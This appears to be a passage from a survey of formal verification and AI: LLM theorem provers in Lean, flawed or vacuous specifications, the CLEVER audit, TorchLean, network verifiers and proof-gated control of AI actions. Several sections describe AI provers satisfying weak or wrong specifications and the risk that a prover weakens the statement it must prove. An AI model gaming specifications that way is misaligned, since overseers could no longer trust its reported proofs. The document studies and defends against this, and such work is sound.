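Two later systems work only on the proof. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, start with a finished program C, a precondition P and a postcondition Q, and the goal is to prove

∀ x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x)).

Their model, which has eight billion weights, first splits this goal G into lemmas and then proves each lemma, using Lean's error messages to revise failed attempts. It rates a split by the score

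S = v · max(0, 1 − d̄ / d(G)).

Here v is 1 if Lean confirms that the lemmas imply the goal and random testing finds no counterexample to any of them, and 0 otherwise. The difficulty d(G) is the number of operators in the statement, and d̄ is slightly above the largest such number among the lemmas. For example, one goal concerns a function that finds the only number that appears once in a list where all the others appear twice. This goal has 18 operators, so a split into lemmas with 7 and 8 operators scores at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56.

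The same score is also the training reward. The model can receive some reward before it can prove any of the lemmas, which partly solves the problem of failed proofs all scoring zero. Reinforcement learning still added only one to three points over training on examples alone.

Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0 per cent of 427 tasks from three test sets, while the next best system proved 23.8 per cent. The other systems had less computing time, and most of them wrote whole proofs without a search. A fairer comparison uses a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, which proved 20.1 per cent of the VERINA tasks by writing whole proofs and 44.9 per cent with Goedel-Code-Prover's search.

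*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, a system built without training a model. An agent running Claude Fable 5 starts other agents to try different strategies or prove lemmas. Each new agent works on its own copy of the project and returns only its result, so failed attempts don't fill up the first agent's memory. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents.

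| Test set | Tasks | Goedel-Code-Prover: proved | EasyProver: proved or refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 68.8% | 100% |
| CLEVER | 161 | 54.0% | 79.0% (of 143 usable tasks) |
| AlgoVeri, classical algorithms | 77 | 62.3% | 100% |
| NTP4VC, conditions from existing verification projects | 600 | – | 99.5% |

EasyProver gets credit for proving a statement false as well as for proving it true. This matters because Li and colleagues found counterexamples to 23 of the 189 VERINA tasks by random testing, so even a perfect prover could have proved at most 166 true. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test Fable 5 without the surrounding system, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the agents and how much from a stronger model.

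### Harder tasks from ordinary Rust

Most of these test sets are nearly exhausted, so Ganguly and colleagues built a new one, AEGIS, which can be built without human experts. A coding agent writes Rust solutions to LeetCode exercises, and Aeneas, the tool used for SymCrypt, translates them into Lean. The pipeline keeps a program only if the Rust and Lean versions give the same outputs on test inputs. A second agent then writes theorem statements about it. This produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 theorem statements.

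EasyProver proved 52.7 per cent of a sample of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. It proved 84.1 per cent of statements about edge cases but only 31.0 per cent of explicit contracts. The translated programs are difficult partly because every addition can overflow and every array access can fail. A proof has to rule out these failures even where they are irrelevant to the mathematical answer.

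Some of the unproved statements may be false, as with the gaps in SorryDB. A proof in AEGIS shows only that the program has the stated property. A model chose that property, and it may be much weaker than what the exercise required.

### A sorting function that returns the empty list

A sorting program has to put its input in order and keep every entry. In Lean, both requirements can go into the type of the result:

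```lean
def Sorted (xs : List Nat) : Prop := xs.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def Sorter : Type :=
  (xs : List Nat) → { ys : List Nat // Sorted ys ∧ ys.Perm xs }
```

The part in curly brackets is a kind of dependent pair, consisting of a list `ys` and a proof that `ys` is a permutation of `xs` in ascending order.

Suppose the author leaves out the permutation clause:

```lean
def WeakSorter : Type :=
  List Nat → { ys : List Nat // Sorted ys }

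def cheat : WeakSorter := fun _ => ⟨[], List.Pairwise.nil⟩
```

`cheat` ignores its input and returns the empty list, which is sorted because it has no entries. Lean accepts it, and the proof is complete and correct. The result type no longer includes `xs`, so it doesn't connect the output to the input.

Errors are harder to notice in a specification that is almost correct. If the specification requires only that the output have the same length as the input, a program can satisfy it by returning a list of zeros. If it requires every member of each list to occur in the other, a program can satisfy it while deleting duplicates, turning `[3, 1, 3]` into `[1, 3]`.

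A condition in one FVAPPS task could leave the same gap. The model writes insertion and removal functions for a heap, a data structure that returns its smallest or largest item first, and proves that removing everything produces a sorted list. A function that discards every item would pass unless another clause requires the heap to keep its items.

An incomplete specification is too weak, which raises benchmark scores, but a specification can also be so strong that no program meets it, which lowers them. A theorem can also be *vacuous*, meaning true only because its assumptions are never satisfied. Bursuc and colleagues manually inspected a sample of successful solutions to their tasks. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had poor translations.

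### The audit of CLEVER

CLEVER has 161 problems with human-written reference specifications. Sosso and colleagues had three systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, attempt every problem and report anything that seemed wrong. They judged 80 of the reference specifications to be faulty. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

In 48 of the 80, the error came from writing the requirement in Lean. The most common pattern, found in 15 problems, was "and" in place of "implies":

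```lean
def intended (xs : List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : Nat, i < xs.length → 0 ≤ xs[i]!

def mistaken (xs : List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : Nat, i < xs.length ∧ 0 ≤ xs[i]!
```

In this illustration, `intended` means that every entry is at least 0. `mistaken` also requires every natural number to be a valid index, so it is false for every list. Another 12 problems had errors caused by how Lean groups the parts of a formula. In 21, the specification was based on a misreading of the description, and some problems had more than one kind of error. Separately, the audit found four problems that were impossible because of other fixed parts of the benchmark. Two depended on open conjectures, one about the Collatz sequence.

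Trying to write a program and prove it correct revealed only about half of the faulty specifications. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the others, GPT-5.4 against 33 and Kimi against 24. A successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right, because a model that is given only a wrong specification can write a program to match it. Models succeed at this more often when the mistake makes the specification weaker.

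### A contest won through a loophole

*zk.golf* (Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen, 2026) describes the rules of a contest with automatic proof checking that the security company zkSecurity opened in July 2026. The contest involves *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let people show that they know data meeting some condition without revealing the data. To build one, a programmer expresses the condition as a *circuit*, a system of equations. The most efficient circuit wins, provided its author submits a Lean proof that it meets the specification.

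The proof has to establish *soundness*, which means that every solution of the equations meets the specification. The equation 1 = 0 is sound for every specification because it has no solutions, and it uses almost no resources. The organisers realised this, so they also required *completeness*, which means that the equations have a solution for every legitimate input.

A group called QED Audit reportedly took over the leaderboard anyway. The details are uncertain, but both requirements apparently had the form P → Q, and entrants could make P false. An implication with a false premise is true whatever Q is, so the proofs would have been valid even for a circuit that did nothing useful. Comparing the submitted theorem with the official copy doesn't reveal the gap if the official copy also contains it.

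A programmer who wants a working circuit might never notice the loophole. But competitors seeking the lowest cost have a strong incentive to find it, because a useless circuit that exploits it beats every working one.

### Testing specifications on examples

The easiest way to check a specification is to test it on answers that people already know to be right or wrong. For the input `[3, 1, 3]`, a sorting specification should accept `[1, 3, 3]` and reject `[]`, `[1, 3]` and `[0, 0, 0]`. Every weak version described above fails at least one of these four cases.

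A tool can also test a specification on random inputs to find cases where it fails. In CLEVER, Li and colleagues found counterexamples to 10 combinations of program and specification this way. Sosso and colleagues cite a separate study that tested the specifications themselves and flagged 18 problems, while the audit found 80. Sosso and colleagues still expect random testing together with an AI reviewer to catch most of the 48 errors in writing Lean, but nobody has measured this.

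Testing also requires a specification that a computer can evaluate, and it cannot evaluate a condition on every natural number by trying them all.

### Proving that bad programs fail

Instead of trying individual answers, an author can prove that a whole program violates the specification:

```lean
def Spec (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, Sorted (f xs) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs

example : ¬ Spec (fun _ => []) :=
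  fun h => absurd (h [1]).2.length_eq (by decide)
```

The function that always returns `[]` doesn't meet the specification, because `[]` would have to be a permutation of `[1]`, and the two lists have different lengths. If someone later deletes the permutation clause, this proof will fail, alerting the team.

*Mutation testing* automatically makes small edits to a correct program to produce faulty ones. A specification that still accepts an edited program may be too weak, although some edits don't change what a program does. Ganguly and colleagues generated mutated programs for AEGIS. They also had a model write statements that were meant to fail, such as ones with a missing precondition. They didn't evaluate either method, so it is still unknown how many wrong specifications these checks would catch.

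Each theorem of this kind excludes one bad program. For sorting, a single theorem can exclude all of them by showing that any two functions that satisfy `Spec` give the same result on every list. Together with one program that satisfies `Spec`, this proves that exactly one function does. It could still be the wrong function, for instance if the specification has ≥ in place of ≤, but ordinary tests will probably reveal the mistake. This method doesn't suit the many tasks that have several acceptable answers, such as compression, where the same data can be encoded in different ways.

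A working program also shows that a specification can be met, and an example input that satisfies the assumptions shows that they are not always false. If the report of the zk.golf loophole is right, requiring such an input would probably have closed it. These checks are easy to add, and requiring them for every specification seems reasonable.

If a simple but slow program already exists, it can serve as the specification, as the readable version of lean-zip does for the faster one. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen wrote the compression step of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, in plain Lean. Claude Opus 4.7 took a couple of nights to produce a circuit and prove that it matched the Lean program. Requiring equality with a reference program specifies the output completely. Using a reference program in a benchmark has a drawback, because a model can copy it as its answer.

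### Comparing independently written versions

Two people who write the same specification separately are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. CLEVER applies this idea by requiring a model to write its own specification from the description and then prove it equivalent to the reference specification. In the audit, this comparison exposed most of the faulty references.

The equivalence check also rejected good specifications. For the 80 problems with a sound reference, Claude wrote an acceptable specification for 77 but could prove only 61 equivalent to the reference. The others mostly reflected different readings of the description, often about inputs at the edge of the permitted range. When the researchers asked Claude to write out every reasonable reading, it gained only four more matches. A failed comparison is therefore a bad way to grade a model, but it can help the author notice a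 useful question, such as what the function should do with an empty list.

Equivalence can also be vacuous. CLEVER's theorem has the form

∀ f, (∀ x, P(f, x)) ↔ (∀ x, Q(f, x)),

where P and Q are the two specifications and f is a program. If no program can meet P on some input, and none can meet Q on some input, both sides are false for every f. The theorem then holds however much P and Q differ elsewhere. Claude proved two such equivalences in the audit. Proving that P(f, x) and Q(f, x) agree for each x separately would close this gap, as would a working program for each specification.

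The comparison works only if the versions are independent. In one case GPT-5.4 reproduced the error in the reference, and only the test cases in a later run exposed it. Different models mostly found the same faults, though. GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them flagged 77 of the 81 problems where the audit traced the fault to the reference or one of its helper definitions. GPT-5.4 also raised eight false alarms, five of them on problems where the description was ambiguous.

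### Human review

Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen argue that people should review specifications and leave the circuits to the checker. A few lines can describe how to verify an RSA digital signature, for example, but an efficient circuit that does so is extremely complicated. A short specification is easier to read, but reviewers also have to notice what is missing from it, and the loophole in the contest suggests that this is difficult even for specialists.

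CLEVER's specifications were short and written by people, yet half were wrong. The people who wrote them readily recognised the errors once somebody pointed them out. People may therefore be much better at judging a specific counterexample than at finding one by reading. That favours having software and models search for bad programs that pass, good programs that fail and inputs on which two versions disagree, while a person decides what the specification should require in each case.

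AEGIS has one agent write each statement and freezes it before another agent tries to prove it, to stop the prover from weakening the specification. People still have to decide what the specification should require. This is easy for sorting, where everyone agrees on the right answer, but much harder for a requirement such as avoiding harm in the physical world, because nobody can list every outcome the specification should exclude.

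## TorchLean: proofs about neural networks themselves

The formal proofs discussed so far are about mathematics or ordinary software, even when a neural network wrote them. Since the late 2010s, solvers have also been able to prove properties of small networks themselves, such as the robustness of an image classifier. Engineers usually train the network in Python, then export it to a file for the solver. If the exporter and the solver interpret an operation differently, the proof applies to a different network from the one the engineers run.

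*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library for defining neural networks, training them and proving theorems about them. The training and the proofs use the same definition of the network.

### Shapes in types

Networks calculate with *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A greyscale image of 8 by 8 pixels is a tensor of shape 8 × 8, and a batch of 32 such images has shape 32 × 8 × 8. PyTorch, the usual Python library for building networks, checks shapes only while a program runs. TorchLean makes the shape part of the type, in essence like this:

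```lean
inductive Shape where
  | scalar : Shape
  | dim : Nat → Shape → Shape

def Tensor (α : Type) : Shape → Type
  | .scalar  => α
  | .dim n s => Fin n → Tensor α s
```

A 2 × 3 matrix is then a function that takes a row number below 2 and returns a function that takes a column number below 3 and returns an entry. Two layers can be connected only if the first layer's output shape matches the second's input shape, and Lean checks this before anything runs.

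TorchLean's shape types catch some errors that PyTorch lets through. PyTorch automatically repeats a small tensor to match a larger one (*broadcasting*). Suppose a network gives ten scores to each image in a batch and has to add a separate constant to each score. If the program repeats the constants in the wrong direction, it adds one constant to all the scores of the first image, another to all the scores of the second, and so on. In TorchLean the programmer has to write out the repetition, and Lean rejects it if the shapes don't match. But if the batch contains ten images, the correct and incorrect repetitions both have shape 10 × 10, so the type check doesn't catch the mistake.

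### One graph for running and proving

TorchLean translates a model into a *computation graph*, a numbered list of operations called nodes. Each node records its operation, the earlier nodes it takes as input, and the shape of its result. TorchLean uses this same graph to run the model, calculate gradients and derive bounds. A theorem that node 7 lies between 0.8 and 1.2 therefore refers to the same node 7 whose value the program computes.

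George and colleagues prove that the translation preserves a program's meaning for a restricted class of programs, but not yet for every model a user can write. TorchLean can also import PyTorch models. According to *TorchLean: Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the import checks the graph's structure and types but doesn't prove that the graph matches the Python program. TorchLean therefore makes the gap between the network people run and the network in the theorem much smaller for models written in Lean, but the gap remains for the PyTorch models that most people train.

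### Arithmetic with 32 bits

Most proofs about networks assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding 2 gives 16,777,218. The result of a long sum can thus depend on the order of the additions, and graphics processors don't always use the same order. George and colleagues cite Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, who used such errors in 2020 to refute robustness results from verifiers.

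Lean's built-in floating-point numbers don't help with proofs because their arithmetic is opaque to the kernel. TorchLean therefore includes its own bit-level definition of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, including the rules for rounding, infinities and invalid results. A second, simpler definition calculates the exact result and then rounds it. George and colleagues prove that the two agree for the basic operations as long as no infinity or invalid result occurs. People can run a network with the first definition and prove bounds on its rounding error with the second.

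Neither definition describes a particular chip, so a theorem about a deployed network has to assume that the chip, the compiler and the numerical libraries follow the 32-bit definition. TorchLean states this assumption explicitly in the theorem.

### Bounding a network with intervals

A robustness theorem covers infinitely many inputs, so they cannot all be tested one by one. *Interval bound propagation* replaces each number with a range that must contain it and calculates with the ranges.

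Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.

ReLU is a common step in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others alone. To find the smallest possible x₁ − x₂, the method takes the smallest x₁ and the largest x₂, which gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Continuing in this way gives:

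| Quantity | Range from intervals | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| y | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Every range except the last is exact. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers, so h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁ and x₂ cancels. The intervals don't record that h₁ and h₂ share the same x₂, so they allow y to equal 0.6, which would require x₂ to be 0.1 in h₁ and −0.1 in h₂ at the same time. As a result, intervals can't prove the true statement "y is greater than 0.7".

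The method is still *sound*, meaning that the true value always lies within the calculated range. George and colleagues prove this for graphs made of supported operations, by induction over the nodes. If the ranges of a node's inputs are correct, the rule for its operation gives a correct range for its output.

### Keeping the connection with linear bounds

CROWN, a method published in 2018, bounds each node by linear expressions in the original inputs instead of by fixed numbers. In the example, both ReLUs leave their input unchanged, so CROWN keeps h₁ as x₁ − x₂ and h₂ as x₁ + x₂. Their sum is 2x₁, which gives y = 2x₁ − 1. CROWN substitutes the range of x₁ only after this simplification, and finds that y lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

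The lower bound is short enough to prove directly in Lean:

```lean
example (x₁ x₂ : ℚ) (hx : 9/10 ≤ x₁) :
    7/10 < max (x₁ - x₂) 0 + max (x₁ + x₂) 0 - 1 := by
  have h₁ := le_max_left (x₁ - x₂) 0
  have h₂ := le_max_left (x₁ + x₂) 0
  linarith
```

`max z 0` is ReLU. The two `have` lines state that ReLU(z) is at least z, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, completes the proof. The proof does not use the range of x₂, so the result holds for any x₂.

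A ReLU is harder to bound if its input can be either positive or negative. Suppose x₂ can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Each ReLU then receives a number between −0.1 and 2.1, and interval bounds only place y between −1 and 3.2. CROWN places the graph of ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the graph's endpoints over this input range. The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, because ReLU(z) is always at least αz.

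With the same α for both units, the lower bound on y is

α(x₁ − x₂) + α(x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2αx₁ − 1 ≥ 1.8α − 1.

For α = 0 this is −1, no better than intervals, but for α = 1 it is 0.8, which is exact. So the choice of slope can determine whether a true statement gets a proof. The best slope depends on what the later layers do with the unit, so a version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes.

The upper line gives y ≤ 1.29, although the true maximum is still 1.2. One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x₂ is between −0.9 and 0.9, both ReLUs return their input unchanged and the bound is exactly 1.2. In the two remaining strips, only one ReLU is still undecided, and the upper line gives 1.23. More splitting would bring the bound closer to 1.2, but the number of cases can double with every undecided ReLU.

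### Certificates for a solver's answer

Searching for slopes and splits takes a large, heavily optimized program, but a much smaller one can check the result. TorchLean lets an outside solver do the search and export a certificate with the bounds at each node, the slopes, and a label marking each ReLU as always on, always off or undecided. Lean then recalculates each node from the nodes before it. If a certificate marks a unit with inputs from −0.1 to 2.1 as always on, Lean rejects the certificate because −0.1 is negative.

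TorchLean's *Verification*, a chapter of the project's guide, separates claims that Lean has proved, claims that a program has checked, and claims that the user assumes. When a checker written in Lean runs and prints that it accepts a certificate, that output alone is not a theorem. A theorem also requires a proof that the checker accepts only correct certificates, and a proof, checked by the kernel, that it accepted this one. According to the guide, the operations covered by the soundness proof for intervals include basic arithmetic, linear layers, ReLU and a few smooth functions, but not softmax, which language models use to compute attention weights.

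Marabou, a solver for questions about neural networks, can also export proofs of its answers. It assumes that the desired property fails, splits the undecided ReLUs into cases, and looks for a contradiction in each case. In the example, the assumption would be y ≤ 0.7. Adding h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, h₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ and twice x₁ ≥ 0.9 gives y ≥ 0.8, which contradicts the assumption. The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 2, which can be checked with a few additions even if finding them takes a long search.

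The original checker for these proofs was a C++ program, so users had to trust its code and its rounding. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a version written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves that version correct. With this checker, users don't have to trust Marabou's search. The equations must still describe the intended network, and the certificate establishes only one property of one trained network.

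### Digits, a fluid and a controller

George and colleagues apply TorchLean to three kinds of network. The simplest recognises handwritten digits. It calculates a score for each of the ten digits from 64 pixel values, in a single linear step with 650 weights. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 images, the checker confirmed that the label stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 0.02, because the lowest possible score for the right digit is still above the highest for any other. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average.

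Some of the other 31 correctly labelled images may be just as robust, because bounding the scores separately ignores how they depend on each other, as in the example with x₂. This network has no ReLU, so a direct formula would give the exact answer for every image. The image example mainly shows that the pieces of TorchLean work together.

A benchmark from the annual competition for network verifiers is more demanding. Its networks also read digits, but they have hidden layers of 256 units each. George and colleagues tried 30 robustness properties from it:

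| Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, in Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Linear bounds, in Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Linear bounds with imported slopes, in Lean | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, graphics processor | 13 | 7.67 s |

Intervals prove nothing here, which suggests their looseness is a practical problem even at this size. The outside solver's 13 results don't count as TorchLean results until Lean has rechecked them. Even the six results from Lean are less secure than a mathematical theorem, because the program used Lean's fast built-in numbers, which the kernel can't inspect, and a Python script converted the networks.

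The second kind is a *physics-informed neural network*, which learns to approximate the solution of a differential equation. One example is Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow:

uₜ + u·uₓ − νuₓₓ = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, ν is its viscosity, and the subscripts denote derivatives with respect to time and position. The left side is the *residual*, which is 0 for an exact solution. TorchLean bounds the network's output and its derivatives, then combines these bounds to bound the residual. Suppose that ν = 0.1 and that in some region u lies between 0.4 and 0.5, uₓ between −0.2 and −0.1, uₜ between 0.05 and 0.08, and uₓₓ between 0.1 and 0.3. The residual then lies between −0.08 and 0.03, so it is within 0.08 of zero throughout that region.

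A small residual doesn't by itself show that a network has found the right solution. A network that outputs 0 everywhere satisfies Burgers' equation perfectly, whatever the fluid was doing at the start. This is the same kind of gap in a specification as the one that lets a sorting function return an empty list. TorchLean's *Scientific ML Verification* therefore calls for a full certificate that covers the boundary conditions or data as well as the residual, and confirms that the equation and the imported weights are the right ones.

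The third use is a controller, a network that steers a physical system towards a target state. A second network represents a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity similar to energy. If this function is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and always decreasing as the system moves, the system settles at the target. The method first trains both networks, then searches for states where the conditions fail and corrects the networks there.

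With networks of width 100, the second stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's bit-by-bit arithmetic, or 80,000 times as long. Of ten trial points, nine had a positive loss in Python and seven did in TorchLean. TorchLean also proved an upper bound of about 0.187 on the loss in a small region. In this method a positive loss normally marks a violation of the conditions, so a bound above zero doesn't rule violations out. For one type of file imported from the outside verifier, Lean checks the format but not the calculation of the bounds, according to TorchLean's *Two-Stage Verification Workflows*. The controller results therefore show that the process works, but they don't prove that the controller is stable.

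### Proofs about the training code

Daniel Selsam, who reported three of the Lean soundness bugs in 2026, had used Lean nine years earlier for a different kind of proof about machine learning. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) presented Certigrad, a training system with a proof that its gradients are correct.

A gradient tells the training program how to change each weight to reduce the error. Mistakes in gradient code are hard to notice because a network can still improve when its gradients are slightly wrong. Some networks also make random choices during training, so a single gradient is only an estimate. Certigrad includes a proof that this estimate is correct on average. A network trained with Certigrad to generate images of digits performed comparably to the same model in TensorFlow, a standard library. The proof assumes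 exact real numbers, but the program ran with floating-point numbers and an unverified library for matrix calculations.

George and colleagues prove that TorchLean's method for combining the gradients of separate operations gives the gradient of the whole graph, provided each operation's gradient is correct. According to TorchLean, the project had proofs for nearly all of its built-in operations by November 2026. The software rejects a proof that only states that the gradient code equals itself, so contributors can't meet the proof requirement with an empty theorem. These proofs also assume exact real numbers.

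A theorem about gradients holds for every network the code trains, however large, because the theorem doesn't depend on the final weights. For the same reason, it can't guarantee anything about how the trained network behaves. If the training images are mislabelled, for example, the network will learn the wrong labels even though the code is correct.

### A car that stays on the road

People usually want a guarantee about a whole system, such as a car, and the network is only one part of it. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) connected Marabou to Agda to prove that a simulated car steered by a network with over 20,000 nodes never leaves the road, despite an unpredictable crosswind and imperfect sensors. They described this as a thousandfold increase in size over earlier proofs of this kind in proof assistants.

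The proof divides the work between the two tools. Let p be the car's distance from the middle of a road that extends 3 units to each side. At each step, the network reads the current sensor value s and the previous one s′, and changes the car's sideways speed by u. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. Marabou proves one property of the network: if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, then

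−1.25 < u + 2s − s′ < 1.25.

A proof in Agda shows that this is enough. If the speed and the wind stayed the same, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last and reach 2p − p′, where p is its current position and p′ its previous one. The network adds u, and the change in the wind adds at most 1. Replacing positions with sensor readings introduces an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the middle. The next reading is then also within 3.25, so the same argument applies at the next step, and by induction the car never leaves the road.

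Neither tool could easily do this alone, because Marabou can't reason about an unlimited number of steps, and writing an Agda proof by hand about thousands of nodes would be impractical. With Vehicle, the engineer writes the property once in a typed language, and a compiler translates it for both tools.

The translation also has to handle what Daggitt and colleagues later named the *embedding gap*. Engineers think about positions on a road, but networks often expect rescaled numbers. If the program converts a reading s to (s + 4)/8 before passing it to the network, the solver has to work with 0.90625 instead of 3.25. An engineer who does the conversion by hand can easily get a boundary wrong and verify the network on the wrong inputs. Vehicle includes the conversion in the specification.

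Agda accepts Marabou's answer without rechecking it, so the solver is part of the trusted base. A verified checker for Marabou's proofs could remove the need to trust the solver, but the model of the car would still be an assumption. If the wind changed by 2 per step, for example, the theorem would still be true but would no longer apply to the car.

### Why this has not reached large language models

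The digit classifier has 650 weights, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion in 96 layers. Faster hardware alone can't make solvers that split cases work on networks that large, because 300 undecided units already allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good solvers avoid most combinations, but α-CROWN still settled fewer than half of the 30 properties of small digit networks.

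Bounds that avoid splitting get looser with depth. If a layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees, interval bounds enclose a rotated square of inputs in an upright square about 1.41 times as wide. After eight of these layers, every point is back where it started, but the interval bounds are 16 times too wide. After 80 layers, they are too wide by a factor of about a trillion. Linear bounds handle pure rotations exactly, but they lose some precision at each undecided ReLU, and later layers can amplify the loss. Language models are even harder to bound because their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input.

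TorchLean includes some theorems about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One theorem bounds the rounding error of a transformer block, given bounds on its weights and on the exact intermediate values. This helps show that the computed result is close to the mathematically defined one, but it doesn't restrict what the model may output. The project also demonstrates sending intervals through a tiny transformer. According to TorchLean, people shouldn't treat bounds as proved if they involve operations outside the supported list, which omits softmax.

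Even an unlimited solver would need a property to prove. For images, "close" has a reasonable definition, since changing every pixel by 0.02 hardly affects what a person sees. Text has no similar measure. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Outputs are just as hard to specify. Proving that a model never explains how to build a weapon requires a formal definition of which texts count as explanations. A second network could classify the texts, but it can make mistakes, and the theorem would show only that it never flags the model's output.

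This last obstacle seems the most fundamental. Better solvers and faster checkers may extend proofs to larger networks, but they can't supply the missing definition. Proving limited properties is more realistic, such as that a program attached to the model rejects certain commands, though that proof would mostly be about the program.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

One possible way around the size problem is to work out how a network does its task and base the proof on that. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to identify the algorithm that a network's weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to prove minimum accuracies for small transformers that find the largest number in a list.

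In the main example, the model takes four numbers as input, each with 64 possible values. Running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists gives its exact accuracy. This counts as a proof, but it is very long and requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof might establish from the weights that the model attends most to the largest number and then outputs the number it attends to. A program can check these facts for pairs or triples of numbers instead of every list. Each proof combines a written argument with a program that calculates the accuracy bound from the weights, so it is less formal than a Lean proof.

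The researchers compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave better bounds for a given proof length. But shortening the proofs generally weakened the guarantees, mainly because of what the researchers call *compounding structureless errors*. An explanation captures most of a weight matrix but leaves small remainders with no apparent pattern. Suppose 1,000 such remainders each contribute either 0.001 or -0.001. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.03 in size. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1. Several parts of the model have such remainders, and the allowances build up much as intervals do.

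Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter about AI with formal safety guarantees, read the paper as roughly a negative result. That seems right as an assessment of the prospects for proofs about large models. The task was so simple that the researchers could test every input, and they understood the models unusually well, yet their short proofs still guaranteed much less accuracy than the models achieved. Nothing suggests that the remainders would be easier to handle in a model with billions of weights.

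The paper also proposes using compact proofs to grade explanations, and this use has had more encouraging results. An explanation that sounds convincing but misses part of the mechanism gives a poor bound. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this test to networks trained to combine any two of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Earlier explanations of these networks gave no useful bound. Using their own explanation, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks, in less time than testing every input. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, so the proofs were hardly needed to establish accuracy, but they showed which explanations were incomplete.

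## Requiring proofs before an AI system may act

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave well. An alternative is to require a proof that each of its actions is safe. The model would submit this proof with each proposed action, such as changing a power grid's settings, and a small checker would allow the action only if the proof was valid. Two position papers recommend this for very capable AI. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls it the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods and recommends pursuing them alongside other approaches.

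### From downloaded programs to dangerous machines

The idea goes back to *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula presented in 1997. Suppose a computer has to run a program from someone its owner doesn't know. The owner publishes a safety policy, for example that the program never accesses memory outside its own area, and the program's supplier sends a proof that the program obeys it. The owner's computer checks the proof against the program. Necula wrote the proofs in a dependently typed language called LF, so checking a proof meant checking a type, as it does in Lean.

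Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this from memory safety to everything that powerful AI does. AI would write the programs and the proofs but not the checker, and people would keep control of the specifications. The programs would generally be ordinary code, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI systems would turn these into code.

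Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that will not run anything without a proof. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. The hardware would block this attack at every stage. The chips would not run an uncertified AI system, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would start without a safety proof. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to the approval of new drugs, except that machines would enforce the rules. Every maker of powerful chips would have to cooperate, because an attacker needs only one supplier that ignores the standard.

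Dalrymple and colleagues' approach can check the output of any AI system, however it works inside, so nobody has to replace the network. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) likewise contrasts Necula's method, which needs access to the program itself, with a certificate for a proposed action, which places no restriction on how the AI system produced that action.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

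Dalrymple and colleagues divide the check into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides evidence that an action meets the specification according to the model.

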